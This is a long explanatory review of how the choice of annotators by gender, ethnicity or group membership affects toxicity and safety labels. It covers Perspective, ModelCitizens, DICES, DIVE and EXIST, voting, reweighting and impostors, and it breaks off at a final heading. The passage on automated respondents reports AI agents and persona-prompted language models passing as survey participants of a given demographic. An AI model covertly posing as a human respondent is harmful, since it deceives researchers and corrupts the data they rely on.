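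To detect this, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed a measure called BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). It is an AUC calculated on toxic comments that don't contain a given identity term and harmless comments that do. A high score means the classifier usually ranks harmless comments naming the group below toxic comments that don't.

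Suppose a classifier gives three toxic comments without the word "gay" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two harmless comments with the word scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one, and the classifier scores the toxic comment higher in five of them, so the BPSN score is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.7. If a website removed everything that scored above 0.65, it would remove the harmless comment in that pair and keep the toxic one.

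An AUC computed only on comments that contain "gay" would not show that a classifier scores all of them too high. If the classifier added 0.4 to each of their scores, the toxic comments would still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC would not change. But the harmless comments would move closer to the removal threshold, or past it.

Goyal and colleagues used the artificial comments to calculate BPSN for 50 identity terms. The control model scored lowest on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The table gives the other two models' scores for these terms and for two terms that describe the African American pool.

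| Term | LGBTQ model | African American model |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| queer | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| homosexual | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| muslim | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| black | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| african american | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The LGBTQ model did better than the control model on all four of the weak terms, though only slightly on "gay". The African American model did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Its score of 0.54 for "homosexual" was close to chance, meaning that it ranked harmless comments with the word above toxic comments without it almost half the time. Yet within the comments containing "homosexual", its AUC was 0.97, so it separated the toxic comments from the harmless ones well but scored both too high.

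This result is the clearest sign in the experiment that the choice of annotators can affect how a classifier treats a group. It also shows the risk of choosing annotators from one minority to make a dataset fairer to minorities in general. The model trained only on the African American pool's labels did best of the three on real news comments, but it was also far more likely to flag harmless posts about gay people.

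The reason for the improvements is less clear. If lived experience caused them, each pool should help most with terms for its own group. The LGBTQ pool's results fit this, but both in-group pools also improved the score for "muslim", although the researchers selected neither by religion. The African American pool had little room to help with "black" and "african american", because these were not among the control model's weak terms. Retraining each model several times, as Binns and Al Kuwatly did with theirs, would show whether the scores for "queer" and "homosexual" reflect the pool's labels or an unlucky training run.

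The artificial comments are useful here because almost everyone would agree on their labels, which is seldom true of real posts. A false positive on a plainly harmless sentence is an error by any group's standard, so the result doesn't depend on which group's labels are treated as correct.

### The end of Perspective

The classifiers from these three experiments are no longer current. Perspective itself was still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

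Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. They found that researchers could measure its biases but not trace them to a cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were, where the data came from or how the labelling was done. For example, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in an early evaluation by Jigsaw, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the annotators, the mix of comments or the training method caused this.

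Experiments like the one with three pools can separate these causes because only the annotators change. In that experiment, the control model and both in-group models were trained with the same method on the same comments about gay people, so differences between their scores must come from the labels or from chance in training.

### When the target group supplies the gold labels

The most ambitious case for in-group labels is *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the target group, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

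The posts are synthetic. The researchers took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities, and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write online conversations around them, some hostile and some harmless. This produced another 4,302 posts, so all 6,822 posts are variations on 2,520 statements.

In-group and out-group labels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, but that rate alone is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. If three quarters of annotators, whatever their identity, would give a post the same label, two randomly chosen groups of three would still reach different majorities about 26% of the time.

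The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because chance would produce about equal numbers in each direction. Overall, out-group annotators called a post toxic when the in-group did not more often than the reverse, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, however, out-group annotators more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were closer to equal in number.

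A builder therefore can't assume that in-group annotators will be stricter. Part of the out-group's strictness may come from the question, which asked about toxicity to the target group. Out-group annotators had to guess how other people would feel, and someone who is unsure may choose the stricter label. Annotators in the three-pool experiment were instead asked whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, and only a third of the comments were about LGBTQ people. These differences could help explain why the LGBTQ pool in that experiment was slightly stricter than the control pool.

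Suvarna and colleagues then trained an open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the in-group labels for 6,153 posts and tested it against the in-group labels for the other 669. It matched 75.2% of them, compared with 64.3% before training. The best of the ready-made systems they tried, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched 69.7%. OpenAI's moderation service matched 63.6% and Perspective 58.6%.

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic. If that is also true of the test posts, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective. The researchers suggest that existing systems do badly because their makers relied too much on out-group labels, but the errors do not fit that explanation well. In this dataset, out-group annotators mostly flagged too much by the in-group's standard, whereas Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service mostly missed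 posts that the in-group called toxic.

The comparison is also circular. Training a model on in-group labels and then scoring it against in-group labels gives it an advantage over any system trained on other people's labels. If the researchers had used out-group labels for both steps, they would have concluded by the same reasoning that out-group labels are best. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop with Perspective, which researchers used to filter language models' training text and then to grade those models, so its errors could be rewarded.

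If fairness means agreement with the people targeted, then their labels are the right gold labels, and the low scores of the ready-made systems are a real finding despite the circularity. But the result can't show that in-group labels are more accurate in any wider sense, or that builders have to use them for training.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers measured how much the choice of training labels mattered by training the same model on three sets of labels and testing each version against the in-group's labels.

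| Training labels | Accuracy | Test posts right, out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| In-group and out-group combined | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

Training on in-group labels raised the model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, and training on out-group labels alone raised it by 8.0. So roughly three quarters of the improvement came from learning the task and the style of the posts, and at most one quarter came from who the annotators were. Of the 669 posts, the in-group version classified two more correctly than the combined version and 19 more than the out-group version. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two-post difference is too small to be meaningful, and even the 19-post lead is uncertain.

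The version trained on the combined labels got almost the same score on the in-group's test, and it had the practical advantage that the builder didn't have to turn away anyone from outside the group. A fuller test would also score all three versions against the out-group's labels, as the experiments on gender did with men and women. The combined version might well do best across the two tests, but the researchers do not report scores against the out-group's labels.

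The trained model also did better than the original on three outside datasets whose gold labels came from other people, with an average F1 of 68.0 out of 100 compared with 64.7. One of them, HateModerate, tests whether a classifier follows Facebook's content policies. These tests avoid the circularity, but they don't include the versions trained on out-group or combined labels, so the gain could come from the extra training on toxic posts, whoever labelled them.

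Training on in-group labels made the model more accurate for every group but barely narrowed the gap between groups. The largest gap in the original model was 19 points, between posts about women and posts about LGBTQ+ people. After training on in-group labels, it was about 17 points, between posts about women (85.0% accuracy) and posts about Latino people (67.6%). These figures are rough because each group has only about 80 test posts on average.

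The gold labels come from only three in-group members per post, and members of a group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. The annotators also came from a narrow part of each group. Of the Jewish annotators, 90% were men, and 93% of the in-group annotators for posts about women were Christian. A model that matches the gold labels therefore agrees with these particular annotators, but other Jewish people or other women might judge the same posts differently.

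### Language models trained on different groups' ratings

Developers also use people's ratings to train chatbots to give less toxic or more helpful replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether it matters whose ratings are used. Chatbots write replies and don't moderate posts, so the study is only indirect evidence about moderation datasets. But it compares the effect of choosing raters with the effect of other decisions dataset builders make.

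The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot replies to prompts related to gender and rated them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did. In the Wikipedia data, women had rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, so recruiting more women could make a dataset stricter or more lenient depending on the material.

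The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to produce the one people preferred. Models trained on women's ratings wrote replies that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, and the researchers describe them as roughly three to five percentage points.

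Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The way the researchers handled disagreement also mattered more than the raters' gender:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
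| One rating per reply, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as taking the majority, because each reply had about three raters. But models trained on average ratings did nearly as well with only one example per reply, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference. A majority vote also discards information that an average keeps, such as whether the minority disagreed mildly or strongly. The poor result for unanimous replies is less informative, because raters agreed on only about 15% of replies, which gave those models little to learn from.

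Ali and colleagues conclude that the models took on the preferences of the groups whose ratings they were trained on. The differences were consistent across seven models, which supports this. But the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the replies. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those white liberals would give, models trained on white liberals' ratings will seem better than they would to other people.

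Black participants had rated the original replies as *more* emotionally aware than white participants had. They may value different things in a reply, so a lower score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean the models trained on their ratings would serve Black users worse. To find out, the researchers would have to ask Black and white participants to rate replies from both sets of models without telling them which was which.

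## How can selection by demographics introduce new biases?

When a builder recruits from one group, majority voting can magnify whatever sets that group apart. Suppose that members of group A each flag a post with probability 0.45 and members of group B with probability 0.60. Five annotators see the post, and it counts as hateful if at least three of them flag it. If all five come from one group and each flags with probability *p*, the chance of a "hateful" label is

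10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five flags. The result is 41% for group A and 68% for group B, so a 15-point gap between people becomes a 28-point gap between datasets.

| Annotators per post, all from one group | Group A's label is "hateful" | Group B's label is "hateful" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 68.3% | 27.6 |
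| 25 | 30.6% | 84.6% | 54.0 |

Extra annotators usually make a label more reliable, but here they only make it reflect one group's view more consistently. A panel of three people from group B and two from group A would label the post hateful 58% of the time.

Voting widens the gap in this example because one group's probability of choosing "hateful" is below one half and the other's is above it. If the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.25, panels of five would produce a "hateful" label 1% and 10% of the time, and the gap would shrink. The choice of group therefore matters most for borderline posts. Soft labels would keep the average gap at 15 points regardless of the number of annotators.

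Changing a panel's make-up also affects real decisions. In jury learning, a different mix of jurors changed 14% of toxicity decisions, according to *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026).

The usual quality check, agreement between annotators, would not reveal that a pool's labels are one-sided. *P1SCO* (2026), which presents a dataset of over 28,000 labels describing social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, found that people from the same demographic group agreed with each other more than the whole pool did. A dataset builder who takes high agreement as a sign of good labels will tend to prefer the single-group pool, even if its labels are more one-sided.

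### Who is available on the platform

Researchers who set a quota for Black women on a crowdwork platform can recruit only those who do crowd work, and crowd workers are not typical of the public. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that Mechanical Turk workers in the United States are disproportionately white and young. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) surveyed people through the marketplace Prolific, and they were more educated and more liberal than the general population.

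Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tasks need a desktop computer. A dataset builder who selects annotators by nationality in those countries will therefore mostly reach people who can afford a desktop computer.

These findings compare whole samples with whole populations, so they do not measure how far the Black women on a platform differ from other Black women. But there is little reason to expect the skew to disappear within a group. The Jewish annotators in ModelCitizens, for example, were nearly all men.

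Even a moderate skew in which members of a group use a platform can reverse a label. Suppose that 60% of a group's graduates and 40% of its other members would call a post hateful. If 30% of the group are graduates, 46% of the whole group would call it hateful. If 60% of the group's members on the platform are graduates, 52% of those members would. A large enough panel drawn from the platform would then label the post hateful on behalf of the group, although most of the group would disagree.

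### When the trait stands in for something else

The trait a dataset builder selects on may not be the one that affects the labels. In *P1SCO*, political ideology and personality predicted people's labels, as did gender, age and nationality. These traits are correlated. If the women on an annotation platform are further to the left than the men, their labels may differ because of politics alone. On another platform, the difference could disappear or reverse.

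A dataset builder who recruited only women could not tell whether their labels reflected gender or politics, because there would be no men with the same politics to compare them with. A second trait can even outweigh the chosen one, as residence outweighed ethnicity in the sexism labels that Mohammadi and colleagues analysed.

The usual demographic forms omit some influences on how annotators label. Fleisig and colleagues note that social media use and opinions on whether toxic content is a problem greatly help to predict hate speech labels. They also cite a study of Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors came from translation, because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English equivalents. Someone comparing annotators by nationality might mistake this effect of translation for a difference in values.

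### People who belong to several groups

Single-trait categories can also hide differences within them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators.

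Across all conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, by the model's estimate. South Asian women were substantially more likely than white annotators to answer something other than "safe". A quota for "Asian women" could therefore make a dataset stricter or more lenient, depending on whether East Asian or South Asian women filled it.

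These estimates are rough. The pool had only 24 East Asian annotators, men and women together. Many of the South Asian annotators may have lived in India, where the researchers recruited some annotators, and the model did not account for country. Letting ethnicity interact with the other factors also improved the model only a little, raising the share of variation these factors explained from 28.1% to 29.7%.

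Annotators in the "Other" category were 2.6 times as likely as white annotators not to answer "safe", the largest result for any single ethnic category. The researchers had created the category by combining four Middle Eastern or North African people, two who had not stated their ethnicity and one who had chosen "other". A dataset builder could not recruit more annotators like these, because the category does not correspond to an actual ethnic group.

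Setting separate quotas for gender and ethnicity does not guarantee that the pool includes every combination of the two. A pool of 100 people can meet quotas of 50 women and 20 Black people with no Black women. Selecting for one minority can also harm another. For example, the classifier trained on labels from an African American pool did worse than the control on harmless posts containing "gay" or "queer".

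### A few people label everything

When fewer annotators qualify, each must label more posts. A job with 10,000 posts and five labels per post needs 50,000 labels, or 100 each for 500 workers. If only 50 of those workers have the required trait, each has to provide 1,000. Fast workers do much more than their share, and Fleisig and colleagues note that dataset builders often set no limit on how many labels one worker can provide. In MuDAS, three people labelled all the comments in each dialect.

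*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied what happens when a few people produce most of a dataset. It used three datasets of sentences or questions written by crowd workers. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 science questions, and a single worker wrote 24% of them.

The researchers trained BERT on OpenBookQA without the questions by five of the less active workers, then tested it on those questions. They repeated this with five different sets of workers. Accuracy was always 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size.

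Those workers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took each of the most active workers in turn and kept that worker's questions out of the training data, then added 10% to 30% of them. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, so the model had previously lacked examples of that worker's habits. Adding the questions made little difference in the third and largest dataset, where 380 people had written about 400,000 sentences.

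The effect is probably smaller in moderation datasets. Geva's workers wrote the text themselves, so the model could learn their phrasing, whereas moderation annotators only label other people's posts. But a classifier can still learn how strict a few annotators are. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test data, which would help reveal this.

A few careless annotators can also make a dataset much less reliable. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that several very active Mechanical Turk workers were labelling without reading. When the researchers replaced those workers' labels, agreement rose from 0.75 to 0.87 in one affected batch and from 0.71 to 0.91 in the other. They later restricted the task to an approved list of workers. This was sensible, but combining such a list with a demographic requirement would leave even fewer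 people to choose from.

### False identities

Reserving paid work for one group gives other people a reason to claim they belong to it. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) report four Mechanical Turk studies in which a substantial number of people misstated their demographics or other characteristics to qualify. They also found that impostors can supply a large proportion of the responses when researchers recruit a rare population.

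Selecting annotators by demographics can let in many impostors even if nearly all workers are honest. Suppose that 20 workers in 1,000 belong to the target group and that 3% of the others lie to get in. The dataset builder then gets 20 real members and about 29 impostors. If the target group were women, and half the workers were women, the same 3% would add only 15 impostors to 500 women. Selection is therefore least trustworthy for small minorities, and an open call would also find the fewest annotators from these groups.

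*MTurk character misrepresentation*, based on five studies, reports that the answers of people who lie to qualify can bear little relation to those of people who really qualify. In a focus-group study, *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* (2026), the researchers suspected seven participants in the first two British groups of lying about their eligibility, partly because some seemed unfamiliar with British supermarkets. Dataset builders don't get such clues when annotators only click one of two buttons.

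Opinion pollsters have measured the problem on a larger scale. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 Americans about four things that almost certainly applied to none of them, such as having visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. People who said they were Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely than white respondents to fail this check. Mercer's explanation is that insincere respondents tend to claim to be Hispanic or young, often falsely.

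Pew Research Center, which published the study, suggests that such people may be trying to qualify for more surveys, since researchers want respondents from these groups. Or they may say yes to everything, including a yes-or-no question about being Hispanic.

False identities can badly distort what a group seems to believe. In a December 2023 online poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel recruited by post from random addresses, the figure was 3%. A dataset builder who recruited young adults online to label Holocaust denial could be similarly misled about what young people find acceptable.

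Checking identities can make a sample less reliable. When Mercer kept only people who matched a commercial voter file, the share of respondents giving implausibly many "yes" answers rose from 7% to 12%. Many of the people removed were genuine respondents who had declined to give their name and address.

Filters by country can also let in people from other countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes tests in which 96% of Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor data used the Indian English names for pictured objects, such as an eggplant. The researchers also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook.

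Annotators who misreport their demographics could make real differences between groups look smaller than they are, because their answers are counted in the wrong group. Several of the studies that found weak effects, including Kumar's, used Mechanical Turk, but they did not limit the work to one gender or ethnicity, so participants had little reason to lie about either.

### Automated respondents

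Some survey respondents may be AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with hidden AI checks to 893 respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed could be people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

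Other researchers have found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that warnings of AI contamination are overstated, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Both sets of tests point to a serious problem on Mechanical Turk, so the dispute is mostly about other platforms. According to Zhang and colleagues, Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

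Even partial use of AI by annotators is a problem for demographic selection. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that language models' answers are less varied than people's and tend to reflect Western norms. Participants can also tell a model to adopt a persona. Someone could claim to be an Egyptian woman and use a model to answer as one, and the dataset builder would then be paying for a model's prediction of what Egyptian women think.

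In one of Rilla's pilot studies on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Labelling usually takes one click, so fewer annotators may consult a chatbot. But an AI agent that controls the browser can also do the clicking.

### The builder's own view

Before recruiting annotators, the builder has to decide which trait matters. To label the reply telling a journalist that nobody needs a girl to explain interest rates, one builder might recruit women, another journalists and a third readers of financial news. Each could call the resulting labels "the affected community's view", even though the three datasets might disagree. The choice depends on whether the builder objects to the reply because it insults women, drives out reporters or spoils a discussion.

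The available categories limit the choice further. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a social theory of annotation, argues that identity is far more complicated than government categories or machine learning models allow. If a dataset builder offers only "man" and "woman" as options, the views of annotators who are neither cannot appear separately.

Selecting workers by demographics may also change how they label. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators in poorer countries may set aside their own judgement for fear of not being paid, like the workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed. If a woman learns that she qualified for a hate speech task because of her gender, she may reasonably conclude that the client expects her to find sexism, and her labels would then partly reflect that expectation.

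Readers could take such choices into account if dataset builders explained them, but many don't. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers reported how annotators were recruited, but they often left out the annotators' demographics.

### Does selection treat identity as a viewpoint?

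Some critics object that recruiting women to supply "the women's view" assumes that such a view exists and that any woman can provide it. This is essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed nature, and it can lead to the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's views from group data. Munir and colleagues argue that age, gender and race "flatten identity" when used as stand-ins for expertise, and would rather match annotators to posts by experience.

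Perspectivism treats disagreement among annotators as information instead of noise. Perspectivist researchers aim to preserve individual views, but Fleisig and colleagues find that their methods often assume demographics alone can explain why people disagree. The evidence on gender and ethnicity supports this criticism, since both leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

The objection is strongest against builders who use a trait to predict labels, and weaker against those who want the people affected to have a say. A builder can recruit women because they deserve a say, without assuming that they think alike. Fleisig and colleagues themselves think it important to hear from people of different backgrounds, even if those people often agree.

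Defenders of selection can also reply that an open call selects people too, though implicitly. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) recruited a worldwide crowd, and a third of its 555 contributors came from Venezuela. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, of whom 46% were Democrats and 28% Republicans. Nobody chose those proportions, which depended on who was on the platform and wanted the work.

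The reply shows that an open call is not neutral, but it does not show that a single-group pool is better. Suppose groups A and B from the voting example each make up half of a website's users, but 80% of a crowd platform's workers belong to group A. Panels of five randomly chosen users would label the post hateful 55% of the time. Panels recruited through an open call on the platform would do so 46% of the time, which is nine points too lenient. If a dataset builder tried to correct this by recruiting only from group B, the figure would be 68%, which is 13 or 14 points too strict and so further from the users' judgement than the open call.

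## What does a diverse pool achieve, and how large must it be?

Recruiting from both groups in chosen proportions avoids the overcorrection that comes from recruiting only one. A diverse pool can also show which groups disagree about a post, but combining the labels by majority vote usually loses most of this information. The right size depends on the purpose. A few labels per post may be enough to train a classifier, but comparing two groups' views of a single post takes dozens of people from each.

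### Quotas and crossed cells

Separate quotas for gender and ethnicity can leave a pool with no Black women. Crossed quotas prevent this by setting a target for each combination of traits, or cell. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used crossed quotas for DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They divided annotators into 12 cells, using three age bands and four ethnic groups, and planned for ten annotators per cell, or 120 in total.

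Each added trait multiplies the number of cells. The first row below is the DICES plan, and the others extend it hypothetically.

| Traits crossed | Cells | Annotators at ten per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Three age bands and four ethnic groups | 12 | 120 |
| The same, plus two genders | 24 | 240 |
| The same, plus three levels of education | 72 | 720 |
| The same, plus three political leanings | 216 | 2,160 |

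Separate quotas for all five traits would involve only 15 targets, which a pool of 120 could meet.

Recruitment rarely fills the cells evenly. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, such as labelling suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age band, compared with 28 and 27 in the other two. Thirteen were multiracial and fitted none of the four planned ethnic groups, which left an average of fewer than eight people in each of the 12 cells.

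Equal cells don't make a pool resemble the public. They give small groups enough members for a researcher to compare them with large ones.

### One annotator per profile

EXIST is a series of contests in which research teams build programs to detect sexism. *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024) describes how six annotators from Prolific labelled each tweet, following guidelines from gender experts. The six were a woman and a man from each of three age bands (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or older).

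*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), another contest on sexism, instead used 19 annotators who were all women. The design restricted only gender, but the 12 who answered a survey were also all 40 or younger, and 11 of them had a degree.

EXIST's panels are balanced, but one person does not reliably represent a whole demographic profile. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 348 annotators of the English tweets called from 10.5% to 93% of their tweets sexist. With about 57 tweets each, nearly all of them would have fallen between about 22% and 61% if they had been equally strict and seen similar tweets. So if the oldest woman on a panel flags very few tweets, that may have nothing to do with her age or gender.

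The same six people also labelled every tweet in their batch, so an unusually strict panel affects about 57 labels. These differences between panels partly cancel out over the 58 English panels. A researcher can use EXIST to estimate how profiles differ on average, but can't tell from one woman's answer what women of her age think of a particular tweet.

The organisers release all six labels. According to *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), they score the contestants' programs twice, once against a single "hard" label and once against soft labels. UNED's *Why EXIST?* describes the 2026 edition, which covers memes and videos and adds recordings of some viewers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity.

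### What annotators from 30 cells flagged

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The researchers combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to make 30 demographic cells. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell from the United States and Britain, and kept 637 annotators after quality checks. Each image got about 32 ratings, roughly one per cell. Annotators scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

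Women rated harm to themselves 1.08 on average, and men rated it 0.85. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55. The largest ethnic gap was between Black and white annotators, where the corresponding probability was 0.57. For harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

Grouping annotators by race and age together showed a difference that grouping by one trait would have obscured. Black annotators agreed with each other 1.12 times as much as with everyone else, but for Black annotators aged 18 to 27 the ratio was 1.39. This younger group had a more distinct view than most, but its members still disagreed a lot, with an agreement score of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

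To see what a narrower pool might miss, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times. They counted the images that the group would flag and the others would pass in at least half of the draws. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type (biased, explicit and violent) that men passed. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that everyone else passed.

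The results for ethnic groups are less reliable than 100 draws make them seem. Each group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly pick the same people. Repeating the draws doesn't test whether six other South Asian annotators would have flagged the same images. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because it uses about 16 ratings from each per image.

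Existing safety checks missed much of what the diverse annotators flagged, particularly bias. Two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and the majority of a panel trained in safety policy all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias images, but only 115 of the 300 explicit ones.

Those misses probably overstate the problem for ordinary content. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier annotators, and for 366 of the 1,000, all five policy-trained annotators had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. The diverse pool's verdict was also stricter because it used the higher of each person's two harm scores. Nobody gave the same questions to an equally large but less diverse pool, so the misses can't all be attributed to diversity.

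### Does this carry over to text?

The group differences seem similar in size to those found for text. The probabilities of 0.55 and 0.57 are close to, for example, the 0.58 estimated for Black and white participants in Sap's study of anti-Black posts.

The claim that diverse annotators catch what trained reviewers miss is harder to extend from images to text, because bias in an image can depend on who appears in it. The prompt "a group of typical scientists" is harmless, but annotators may object to the resulting image if all the scientists are white men. A text post rarely involves that kind of implicit choice about appearance, though it can rely on stereotypes in other ways.

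In DICES-350, by contrast, the diverse pool's majority was usually more lenient than the safety expert when they disagreed, which they did on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. The majority was more lenient even though a "yes" to just one of 16 detailed questions made an annotator's overall rating unsafe. A builder who recruits a diverse pool can't assume that it will be stricter than the experts, especially after a majority vote.

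### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 80 men and 20 women judge the reply about interest rates, and 30% of the men and 60% of the women call it hateful. That is 24 men and 12 women, or 36 people out of 100, so the majority label is "acceptable", as it would be if the builder had recruited only men.

A more balanced pool doesn't necessarily help. If 50 men and 50 women were drawn at random from people with these views, an average of 45 would flag the reply, and a majority would call it hateful only about 12% of the time. An EXIST panel has three women and three men, so if all the women call a tweet sexist and all the men disagree, the vote is tied.

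Reweighting corrects the proportions after the labels are collected. To give men and women equal total weight, the builder multiplies each man's label by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 24 men who flagged the reply now count as 15 people and the 12 women as 30, so the share who flagged it rises from 36% to 45%.

The price is precision, because a few people now carry much of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

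effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64.

Reweighting thus gives the pool the balance of 50 men and 50 women, but the precision of only 64 people. It also assumes that the 20 women are typical of the women the builder wants to represent. If they are unusually young or left-leaning, reweighting gives their unusual views more influence.

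At 45%, the people who object to the reply are still a minority. Reweighting would change the decision only if the threshold were between 36% and 45%, as on a website that hides posts when 40% of people object.

The table shows what a classifier could learn from the same 100 labels under different methods.

| Method | Label for the reply |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Acceptable |
| Soft label | 36% hateful |
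| Soft label reweighted to equal shares | 45% hateful |
| Separate labels by gender | Men: acceptable (30%). Women: hateful (60%) |
| Jury chosen by the moderator | Depends on who gets the seats |

A soft label shows how much annotators disagreed, but not which annotators held which view. A pool in which men and women think alike could produce the same 36%. In MuDAS, training on soft labels brought classifiers only slightly closer to how the annotators had actually split.

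A dataset can keep a separate label for each group, as Lee and colleagues did for five countries. Separate labels are the most informative choice if each group has enough annotators, but the moderator still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Removing a post if any group objects would increase false positives, while removing it only if all groups object would let the least sensitive group overrule the rest.

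### Choosing a jury

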